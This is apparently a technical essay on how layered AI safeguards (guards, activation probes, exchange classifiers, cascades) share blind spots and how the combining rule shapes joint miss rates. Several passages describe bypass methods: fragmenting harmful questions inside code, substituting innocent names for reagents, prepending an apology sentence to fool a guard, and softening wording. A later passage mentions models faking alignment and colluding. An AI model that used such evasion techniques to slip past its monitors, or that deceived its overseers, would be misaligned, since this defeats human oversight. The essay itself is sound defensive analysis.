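# Redundancy in layered AI safeguards: training each layer to suffice alone or only in combination

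## Safeguard layers and two ways to train them

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually protect them with several safeguards at once. One safeguard may check what the user types, another may check what the model writes back, and the model itself is trained to refuse some requests. A safeguard layer, or layer for short, is any component that can stop a harmful request or answer. Security engineers combine layers so that one may catch what another misses, and they call this defense in depth. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) compares it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which every slice has holes but the holes do not line up.

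A stack of layers has redundancy when another layer is likely to stop a case that one layer misses. Adding layers does not guarantee this, and the way developers train them may matter a good deal. Developers can train each layer to recognise harm by itself, or train several layers together so that only the combined verdict has to be right. Layers trained together might each be useless without the rest, so if one failed, the whole stack would fail.

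### One request on its way through the stack

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas. An input guard usually checks the request first. A guard is a separate language model trained to classify text as harmful or harmless, and an input guard reads only the prompt. Anthropic trains its guards on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The guard returns a score, and the system blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold. A layer's score or verdict is called its signal.

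If the input guard lets a request through, the protected model may still refuse it. The model learns to refuse during its own training, so this safeguard remains when the developer switches off all the added ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains it. Older models learned to answer in full or decline based on the user's apparent intent, which proved brittle. OpenAI's o3 model declined a bluntly worded question about lighting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but answered a version that sought the same information in the tone of an engineering exercise. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to grading the answers themselves. The model first learns from examples written by a reasoning model with the safety policy in its prompt. It then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward r = h × s, where h is the answer's helpfulness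 and s is its compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. The reward does not account for what an outside guard would have done with the answer.

As the model processes a request, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts labelled by whether they sought help with a cyberattack. Training minimised cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. A probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. Google now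 uses such probes in public versions of Gemini.

An output guard checks the model's answer, often while the model is still writing it. It is trained on answers labeled harmful or harmless. A variant, the exchange classifier, checks the answer together with the request that led to it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an exchange classifier at Anthropic, along with a probe that monitors the protected model's activations throughout the exchange. They used another guard's graded scores as the probe's training labels.

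Some checks run offline, after the user has received the answer. They can compare many conversations but cannot retract an answer. Anthropic adds offline classification and threat intelligence to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack of trained refusals, guards, classifiers on activations and offline detection, with wider monitoring of high-risk users. Another set of classifiers reads the model's written reasoning and its actions and stops what looks unauthorised.

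Some layers have no training objective. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measures a seven-layer stack that includes a system prompt that primes the model to refuse, and a procedure that runs the model on several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The choice between separate and joint training applies only to layers that are trained.

### Signals that suffice alone and signals that work only together

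A signal is sufficient alone if it separates harmful from harmless cases to the required standard without any other signal. Two signals are only jointly informative if they separate the cases together but neither does so alone.

A two-bit example shows the difference. Suppose two layers each output a 0 or a 1, all four combinations are equally common, and a case is harmful exactly when the bits differ (the exclusive-or function). One bit alone gives no information about harm, because the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the chance of harm remains one half. Both bits together always determine whether the case is harmful. Now suppose instead that each bit copies the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Either bit is then enough to identify harm, so the system can lose one layer without losing any accuracy. A test that scored only the two layers together would give both designs a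 perfect score.

Deployed safeguards are not this clear-cut, but Cunningham and colleagues encountered a similar case. Attackers had told the model to replace the names of chemical reagents with innocent terms such as "food flavorings". An output guard that read only the answer had little sign of harm to detect, because the substitutions were explained in the prompt. The remedy was an exchange classifier, a single layer that reads both the prompt and the answer. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of input and output guards, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. Two is a small count, and the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output guard, so context may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the case shows a limit of training, since no loss function can make a layer's signal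 sufficient alone if the layer never receives the half of the exchange needed to interpret the other half.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory has a vocabulary for these cases. The mutual information between a signal and a label is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about the label. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that several signals carry about a label into parts, a scheme they named partial information decomposition. Redundant information is available from either signal. Unique information is available from one signal and not from the other. Synergistic information appears only when someone reads the two together. For a label Y and signals S₁ and S₂,

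I(Y; S₁, S₂) = redundant + unique to S₁ + unique to S₂ + synergistic

I(Y; S₁) = redundant + unique to S₁

In the exclusive-or example, the label carries one bit of information, all of it synergistic. If both signals copy the label, the whole bit is redundant. If one signal copies the label and the other never changes, the bit is unique to the copy.

Quantifying less tidy cases requires a definition of the redundant part. For each value of the label, Williams and Beer took the smallest amount of information that any one signal gives about that value, then averaged these amounts over the values. Later researchers found faults in this measure, and *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy all the desired axioms with more than two signals. The division still works well enough for two layers.

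"Redundant information" is different from "redundancy" in the engineer's sense. Suppose half of the traffic is harmful, and a system blocks whatever either of its two layers flags. Neither layer ever raises a false alarm, and each misses a tenth of the harmful cases. The system misses a tenth of the harmful cases if both layers miss the same ones, but it blocks all of them if the layers' misses don't overlap.

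| | Both miss the same tenth | They miss different tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of each layer | 10% | 10% |
| Redundant information | 0.76 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Synergistic information | 0 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Harmful cases that pass both layers | 10% | 0% |

The redundant information is the same in both columns, even though the second layer is useless as a backup in one stack and perfect in the other. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) argues that redundant information should depend only on how each signal relates to the label on its own, and that only synergistic information should depend on how the signals occur together. The measure of Williams and Beer has the same property. Co-failure, when two layers miss the same case, depends on how their signals occur together, so the amount of redundant information does not reveal it. The table also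 shows that synergy is not a defect in itself, but it is dangerous when the signals carry no other information, as with exclusive-or.

Two layers that are each sufficient alone may still fail on the same cases, unless "sufficient" means catching every case. How much this weakens the combined safeguard depends on how correlated their misses are.

### Two objectives

Training adjusts a model so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output lies from the correct label. With several layers there is a choice of which output to measure. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, write down both options for ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions a system averages. Let f₁ to fₙ be the outputs of n layers on one case, y the correct label and L the loss. Then

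per-layer objective: [L(f₁, y) + L(f₂, y) + … + L(fₙ, y)] / n

joint objective: L([f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ] / n, y)

The per-layer objective computes a loss from each layer's own output and sums the losses. Dividing the sum by the number of layers doesn't change which solution is best. The joint objective combines the layers' outputs and computes a single loss from the result. The outputs could be combined by averaging or, in a safeguard stack, by any other rule that turns several signals into one verdict.

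The joint loss and the per-layer loss can differ widely. Suppose the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the loss is the squared error. On a harmful case, one layer outputs 2.5 and the other −0.5. Their average is exactly 1, so the joint loss is zero and joint training has nothing to correct. The per-layer loss is 2.25, because each output is off by 1.5. If the system had to rely on the second layer alone, it would score this harmful case below 0, the ideal value for a harmless one.

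The two objectives also give different results on the two-bit examples. Where the label is the exclusive-or of the bits and each layer reads only one of them, a per-layer objective cannot train either layer to do better than guessing one half. A joint objective can reach zero loss if the combining rule is more expressive than an average. An average fails because, whatever scores the layers assign, their total over the two matching pairs of bits equals their total over the two differing pairs. Where each bit copies the label, the per-layer objective pushes both layers to learn the copy. A joint objective with a learned combining rule can reach zero loss once one layer has learned the copy and the rule ignores the other layer, which then has no pressure to learn.

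In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) draw a similar contrast between naive Bayes, which trains each input feature separately to predict the label, and logistic classification, which trains each feature to work well in the context of all the others. They note that naive Bayes often does much better when there is very little training data. Their observation concerns input features, and safeguards may behave differently.

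Layers can be trained separately even if their signals are combined at run time. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe and the guard were first trained separately, and the verdict on suspicious exchanges is a weighted sum of their scores, 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the guard's.

The central question is whether the per-layer objective preserves redundancy and whether the joint objective destroys it. The formulas alone don't answer this. The joint objective allows every layer to be sufficient alone but doesn't require it. The per-layer objective trains each layer to perform as well as it can alone, but doesn't account for whether two layers miss the same cases.

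### Relying on another layer, and failing alongside it

Two layers can let the same harmful case through because one has come to depend on the other and fails when the other fails. They can also do so without interacting, if they share a weakness.

Hinton and colleagues named this dependence co-adaptation. They described it inside a single network, where a feature detector becomes "only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors". Their remedy, dropout, switches off a random half of the network's internal units on each training case, so that no unit can depend on another being present. Training has produced co-adaptation between safeguard layers if one layer works only as long as another behaves as it did during training.

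*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows that guards that read a model's answers can come to depend on how that model refuses. Training data for such guards often takes harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". A guard can therefore lower its loss by labelling answers harmless whenever they contain the wording of a refusal. The paper tested for this by adding only the sentence "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful answers. WildGuard, a guard trained on that dataset, had caught 67% of the 282 harmful answers in the test set. The added sentence flipped its verdict to harmless on 38% of the 282, more than half of those it had caught. Three control sentences,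 one of them about the capital of France, together flipped fewer than 1%. WildGuard therefore depends on the model either refusing fully or complying without an apology, and can miss harmful answers that begin with one. This dependence came from the data, since WildGuard was trained on labelled examples with its own loss and no joint objective.

Layers can also miss the same requests without relying on each other, because they share a blind spot. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording while keeping the intent fixed. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect. The model refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Of these, four text guards each let through between 153 and 321 when set to flag 1% of harmless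 prompts. The guards read only the prompt, so their verdicts did not depend on the model. Karne attributes the overlap to the model and the guards having both learned to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. One guard, Qwen3Guard, flagged 26% of the indirect requests that the model answers. It flagged 100% of them when its internal activations were shifted towards those of bluntly worded requests, with the text unchanged.

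Probes fall between the two cases. A probe reads the protected model's own activations, and Karne found that softer wording lowers the model's internal reading of harm, which also lowers the probe's score. This can happen even if the probe never adapted to the model's refusals, as long as it reads a quantity that fails when they do.

In principle, an experimenter can tell reliance from a shared blind spot by holding the harmful content fixed and changing what the other layer does. If the verdict changes, as WildGuard's did, the layer was relying on the other one. If the verdict stays wrong regardless, the weakness is in the layer itself, though other layers may share it. The distinction matters for training because computing the loss from one layer's output removes one way that layer can learn to rely on others, through the combined score, but does not remove shared weaknesses. Alotaibi and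 Ahmed point to a possible source of these weaknesses in their own stack, where every layer is wrapped around the same model, even though the learned layers, apart from two probes, have no training data in common.

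## How the chance of a joint miss is calculated

When either of two layers can block a request, a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. The share of harmful requests that both layers miss is the joint miss rate. People usually estimate it by multiplying the layers' individual miss rates, so two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests should together miss 1%. This is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the other's chance of missing. Layers with a shared blind spot don't meet this condition, so multiplying their miss rates gives the wrong result.

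### Two layers on the same case

Give both layers the same set of harmful cases. Let b₁ equal 1 if the first layer misses a case and 0 if it catches it, and define b₂ likewise for the second layer. The averages of b₁ and b₂ over all cases are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product b₁b₂ equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which gives

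joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(b₁, b₂)

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed use this identity for safeguard stacks. It holds exactly, however the layers work. For two layers that each miss 10% of cases, the product is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. The pair misses 1% of cases if ρ = 0 and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% if ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, the second layer catches 45% of the cases that the first layer misses, half the 90% that an independent layer would catch. The correlation is 1 if the layers miss exactly the same cases, and −0.11, the lowest value possible at these miss rates, if they never miss the same case.

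The formula requires both layers to judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that deployed layers often run in sequence, so a layer that rewrites the prompt changes the input to the next one. The correlation is also hard to compare between pairs of layers, because it can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum for p₁ ≤ p₂ as √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). For layers that miss 1% and 10%, this is 0.30, and at that value the weaker layer catches nothing that the better one misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, the same correlation would give a joint miss rate of 3.7%, which is still a useful improvement over one layer.

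With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the chance that all of them miss. Suppose that three layers each miss half of the cases and that every pair is uncorrelated. If the layers were independent, all three would miss 12.5% of cases together. But the same pairwise correlations also allow a joint miss rate of 0%, if the third layer misses exactly when the other two disagree, or 25%, if it misses exactly when they agree.

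### Why hard cases make separate components fail together

Having perfectly isolated teams build components does not guarantee that the components' errors will be independent, though engineers have often inferred that it does. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, a computer runs them all, and the majority output is used.

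Their model imagines a large population of programmers. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on it. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input. Now pick two programmers at random and independently. On a given input, both of their programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the joint failure rate is

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

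Multiplication gives the squared mean. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so when difficulty varies, randomly chosen pairs of layers fail together more often, on average, than multiplication predicts.

An example with two safeguard layers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each layer misses with probability 0.01 on 90% of harmful cases and with probability 0.91 on the other 10%, the hard cases. Within each group, the layers miss independently. Each layer then misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10% of cases overall. The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3%, and the correlation is 0.81. The misses are correlated even though neither layer influences the other, because a miss by one layer raises the probability that the case is hard from 10% to 91%, which makes the other layer more likely to miss too.

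The error in multiplying the layers' miss rates comes from variation in difficulty across cases, not from the average difficulty. If two layers each missed every harmful case with probability 0.1, the joint rate would be exactly 1%. Eckhardt and Lee warn against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence. Multiplication can be even less accurate for reliable components, because their few failures may be concentrated in a small set of inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with four possible programs and five inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and a random pair fails together 0.37% of the time, about a hundred times the rate that multiplication gives.

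Training each layer separately, with its own loss, data and developers, would at best reproduce the independent draw that Eckhardt and Lee assume, so the variance term would remain. Karne's indirectly worded requests look like hard cases of this kind for both the protected model and the guards.

Adding components still helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for software versions with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, using a hypothetical distribution of difficulty that they thought realistic. With difficulty varying, a majority vote needed seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five under independence.

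### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Under the model, joint failures should exceed the independent rate, but the model does not show by how much in practice. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for a program that would read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. The experimenters ran the resulting 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on a million random inputs and compared every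 output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. The observed number was about ten times that, or roughly 100 standard deviations higher. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

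The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom does not explain them. In a million tests, one Virginia program failed 323 and one Irvine program failed 936. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. The Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. The correlation between their failures is only 0.59, but that is the highest possible with such unequal failure rates.

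Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings that many people might have. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, or because compilers and tests catch one-off slips but leave common misconceptions behind. If the second explanation is right, improving each safeguard by testing it alone could lower every layer's miss rate while making the remaining misses more alike.

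The experiment covered one task, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson do not conclude that redundancy is useless, and Littlewood and colleagues report that the average majority vote among three of these programs was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some three-program systems were worse than some single programs.

### Methods that find different cases hard

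Eckhardt and Lee assume that all components come from one population, so what is hard for one is hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If one team works by method A and another by method B, with different programming languages or testing regimes for example, each method has its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes

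(mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can also be negative, which makes joint misses rarer than they would be if the layers were independent. If the hard tenth of cases for one of the two layers above does not overlap with the hard tenth for the other, each layer still misses 10% overall. On 80% of cases, each layer misses with probability 0.01. On the remaining 20%, one layer misses with probability 0.91 and the other with probability 0.01. The joint miss rate falls from 8.3% to 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected under independence.

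Real methods may not differ this much. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the later review calls rather contrived. But using different methods can help even without negative covariance. If two methods are equally reliable and their difficulty functions differ at all, a pair with one component from each will on average miss fewer failures than a pair built by a single method. With three methods and five components, any one of which can stop a failure, the best plan is to divide the components as evenly as possible, with two from each of two methods and one from the third.

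A layer that uses a different method can be so unreliable that a second copy of the better method would be a better choice. But two weaker layers can also miss less together than two stronger ones if their misses overlap less. Suppose layers A and B each miss the same 5% of cases, while C and D each miss 10% independently. A and B do better when each layer is tested alone, so a per-layer objective would favour them, but together they miss 5% of cases, while C and D together miss 1%.

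Developers who don't assume that layers fail independently have to measure the joint miss rate, which takes many trials when the rate is low. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to establish with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials, and 46,000 to establish that it fails at most once in 10,000. If two layers were known to be independent, about 460 harmful cases without a miss would establish a 1% bound for each, and multiplying the bounds would give one in 10,000 for the pair. Otherwise, developers have to test the pair together on 46,000 cases without a joint miss.

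### How many independent layers a stack is worth

Yang proposes a more readable scale for the joint miss rate, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, for two layers √(p₁p₂). The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Two independent layers give n = 2. The pair with a joint miss rate of 5.5% gives ln(0.055) / ln(0.1) = 1.26, so the second layer adds about a quarter of what an independent one would on this scale. Yang devised the measure for layers that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect, where two language models acting as judges came to somewhere between 1.2 and 1.6 layers.

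Under perfect coupling, the other layers miss everything the most accurate layer misses, so the joint miss rate equals the lowest individual rate. The scale's floor is therefore ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g). This is 1 if the layers have equal miss rates, but 1.33 for two layers that miss 1% and 10%. At 1.33, the weaker layer in that pair catches nothing that the stronger one misses, so Yang reports the floor next to every value.

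Reliability engineers use an older measure, the beta factor, to study common-cause failures, which Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines as failures of several components through a single shared cause. For example, two pressure sensors may both read wrongly because solids plug the pipe that feeds them or because a technician miscalibrates both. The beta factor is the probability that a failure in one component comes from a cause that also takes out the others. It rises as the number of equivalent layers falls, but it does not by itself measure the worth of a stack. It also leaves out joint misses that happen by coincidence. If two independent layers each miss 10%, the beta factor is zero, although each layer misses a tenth of what the other misses. And because it is a probability, it cannot go below zero to describe layers that miss together less often than independent layers would.

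| Two layers that each miss 10% | ρ | Joint miss rate | Share of one layer's misses that the other also misses | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different hard cases | −0.09 | 0.19% | 1.9% | 2.72 |
| Independent misses | 0 | 1% | 10% | 2 |
| Moderate correlation | 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 1.26 |
| Same hard cases | 0.81 | 8.3% | 83% | 1.08 |
| Identical misses | 1 | 10% | 100% | 1 |

All of these figures depend on the mix of cases, which an attacker can change. If an attacker learns to send only the hard cases from the fourth row of the table, the two layers miss independently, so the correlation drops from 0.81 to zero and the pair counts as two full layers. The pair still lets through 83% of those attacks. The number of equivalent layers measures how much the misses overlap but gives little indication of how many there are, so it has to be reported with the joint miss rate. Yang likewise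 presents the measured values as describing particular collections of cases, with no guarantee against an adversary who adapts.

### Shared failure conditions among alignment techniques

For some safeguards, nobody has counts of joint misses because the failures have not yet occurred or would be catastrophic. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) tried to reason about overlap without such counts. They start with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together would be one in ten billion if the failures were independent, and one in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

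They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people in RLHF, another AI in RLAIF, and a weaker supervisor in weak-to-strong generalisation. Another technique, debate, has AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts. Iterated amplification builds a stronger system by having a person set subtasks for weaker ones. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned during training, collusion between AI systems, and unwillingness to spend the extra resources a safe method requires.

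The overlap is greatest among the techniques that are cheapest to adopt. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six of the seven conditions, and RLHF is vulnerable to all of those six except collusion. Dung and Mai trace this overlap to the training pipeline that all three share. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only that weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though whether debate works in practice is an open question.

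Dung and Mai's table applies the difficulty argument in a coarse form, with a condition that defeats two techniques acting as a hard case for both. But an entry in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under the condition, which leaves the joint failure rate almost undetermined. Suppose a condition arises with probability 0.1 and two techniques then fail independently. If each fails with probability 0.91, both fail 8.3% of the time. If each fails with probability 0.2, both fail 0.4% of the time, yet the table entries would be the same. The entries are also judgments from argument, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and they are not always consistent. For example, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for iterated amplification, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. A comparison like this can suggest which pairs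 of techniques are worth testing together, but it can't supply a value for ρ.

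## How the combining rule decides what each layer must do alone

The joint miss rate is the whole stack's miss rate only if every layer can block a case by itself. Many stacks combine their layers differently, and the combining rule determines how much each layer must do alone. The main rules are a veto, a cascade and a combined score.

### Vetoes and cascades

Under a veto, the system blocks any case that at least one layer flags. A harmful case gets through only if every layer misses it, so the stack never misses more than its best layer does, even if an attacker has defeated the rest. However, a veto also causes more false alarms. If two layers each independently flag 1% of harmless traffic, the system blocks 1.99% of it.

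In a cascade, the first layer checks everything and the second checks only what the first flags. In the simplest version, the system blocks a case only if both layers flag it. Cascades save money because a cheap first layer can clear most traffic without running the expensive second one. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, whose first stage quickly discarded most negative examples. A cascade also reduces false alarms. The two layers that block 1.99% of harmless traffic under a veto would block only 0.01% of it in a cascade.

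But a miss by the first layer is final, because the second layer never receives the case. If p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates that the two layers would have on all harmful cases, and p₁₂ is their joint miss rate, the system misses

veto: p₁₂

cascade: p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂

Two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases miss 1% under a veto and 19% in a cascade. A cascade always misses at least as much as its worst layer. Overlapping misses remove most of a veto's benefit, but they lower a cascade's miss rate. If the two layers tend to miss the same cases and their joint miss rate is 8.3%, as in the earlier example, the cascade misses 11.7%. The layers of a cascade back each other up only against false alarms, since both must wrongly flag a harmless request before the system blocks it.

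The first layer of a cascade therefore has to catch nearly every harmful case alone, but it can flag many harmless ones. Developers usually do this by giving it a low threshold. Under a veto, every layer has to keep its false alarms low on its own, but any one layer can miss many harmful cases.

### Reading the signals together

A combined score can catch more harmful cases than either rule. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) identifies the test that misses the fewest harmful cases at a given false-positive rate, when harmful and harmless cases each come from a fixed, known distribution. The test divides the probability of the observed combination of signals among harmful cases by its probability among harmless ones, and blocks the case if this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold.

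Suppose two layers each output a normally distributed score with variance 1. The mean is 0 on harmless cases and 2 on harmful ones, and within each group the two scores are independent. For scores s₁ and s₂ the likelihood ratio is

exp(2s₁ + 2s₂ − 4)

This rises with the sum of the scores, so the best test is a threshold on the sum or, equivalently, on the average.

Suppose the system may block at most 1% of harmless traffic. One layer alone then needs a threshold of 2.33 and misses 63% of harmful cases. Under a veto, the two layers share the 1%, so each may flag only about 0.5% of harmless traffic. Their thresholds rise to 2.57, each layer misses 72% of harmful cases, and the pair misses 51%. The sum of the two scores has a mean of 0 on harmless cases and 4 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Its threshold is 3.29, and it misses only 31% of harmful cases. The sum does better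 because it catches cases that get moderately high scores from both layers. For example, two scores of 1.8 add up to 3.6, which is above 3.29, although each score is well below 2.57.

Suppose an attacker finds a wording that lowers the first layer's mean score on harmful cases from 2 to −2 but does not change the second layer's score. The mean of the sum falls to 0, the same as for harmless traffic, so the system misses 99% of these attacks. The veto misses 72%, because the second layer still works as well as before.

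| Combining rule, with 1% of harmless traffic blocked | Misses on ordinary harmful cases | Misses when an attacker lowers one score to a mean of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 51% | 72% |
| Cascade, each layer flagging 10% of harmless traffic | 42% | over 99.9% |
| Sum of the scores | 31% | 99% |
| Veto combined with the sum | under 40% | 79% |

The last row is a compromise that gives half of the budget to the sum and a quarter to each layer's own veto. The system blocks a case if the total is high or either score is very high. This catches more ordinary cases than the veto alone, and an attacker still cannot defeat it by fooling one layer.

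Joint reading can even use a score that is useless alone. Suppose the second layer measures how technical the wording is, and its score has the same distribution on harmful and harmless cases. Suppose also that technical wording tends to raise the first layer's score, so that the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. Subtracting 0.8 times the second score from the first then removes much of the noise, and the miss rate drops from 63% to 16%. Under a veto, the second layer would only add false alarms. But an attacker who raises the second score by 2.5 without changing the first cancels the whole signal, and the system again misses 99%.

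A joint objective would favour this arrangement because it lowers the loss on the training distribution. The second layer could not learn this role from a per-layer objective, since its score has no relation to the label. Per-layer training therefore suits a veto, where a layer helps only by recognising harm itself. If the traffic never changed, per-layer training would be less accurate than it could be. But some people change the traffic on purpose to get past safeguards, and the optimality of the likelihood ratio does not protect against that.

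### From separate guards to one exchange classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a series of safeguards against questions about weapons of mass destruction, have used all three combining rules. They are named after the "constitution" of written rules about what the model may and may not help with, which Anthropic uses to generate the guards' training data. The first generation had an input guard and an output guard, either of which could block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these guards reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

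The model's own refusals missed 86% of the attacks, and the model and guards together missed 4.4%. These two figures measure redundancy directly, and together they show that the guards let through about 5% of what the model missed. Testing whether the misses were independent would also require the guards' miss rate on the attacks that the model refused. The guards increased the computation required by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

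Later testing found a weakness in checking the two sides of a conversation separately. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful question through a long piece of code, then tells the model to reassemble the question and answer it in a disguised format. The input guard receives harmless-looking fragments, and the output guard receives text it may not recognise as harmful. Each guard has only part of the evidence, so both miss the attack and a veto does not help.

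Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Under two attacks that combined fragments with disguised answers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, given the gap between these two scores, attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

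The exchange classifier is a single layer that reads the prompt and the answer together. It first assesses the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. A question hidden in pieces often becomes visible once the model starts putting them together. Anthropic's existing input guard worked well when given whole exchanges, so Anthropic did not need a new training method. The exchange classifier replaced both of the older guards, so the system gained context but lost a separate second check. Cunningham and colleagues tested it alone, but note that developers could keep an output guard alongside it. On its own, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two older guards combined.

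To reduce that cost, Anthropic built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The second was a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was about a third of its size. The developers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The first stage still accounted for 77% of the cost because it ran on all traffic. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage guard would have given a threefold saving without a cascade.

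### Adding a probe to the guard

The next step was to replace the small first-stage guard with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run. The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one then gives dangerous instructions. An ordinary loss at every token would push the probe towards a probability of one half on that harmless paragraph.

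Cunningham and colleagues used a weighted loss to avoid this. Let z̄ₜ be the probe's score at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and let y be the label of the exchange. BCE is the cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no label, and σ is the function that converts a score into a probability. Then

loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

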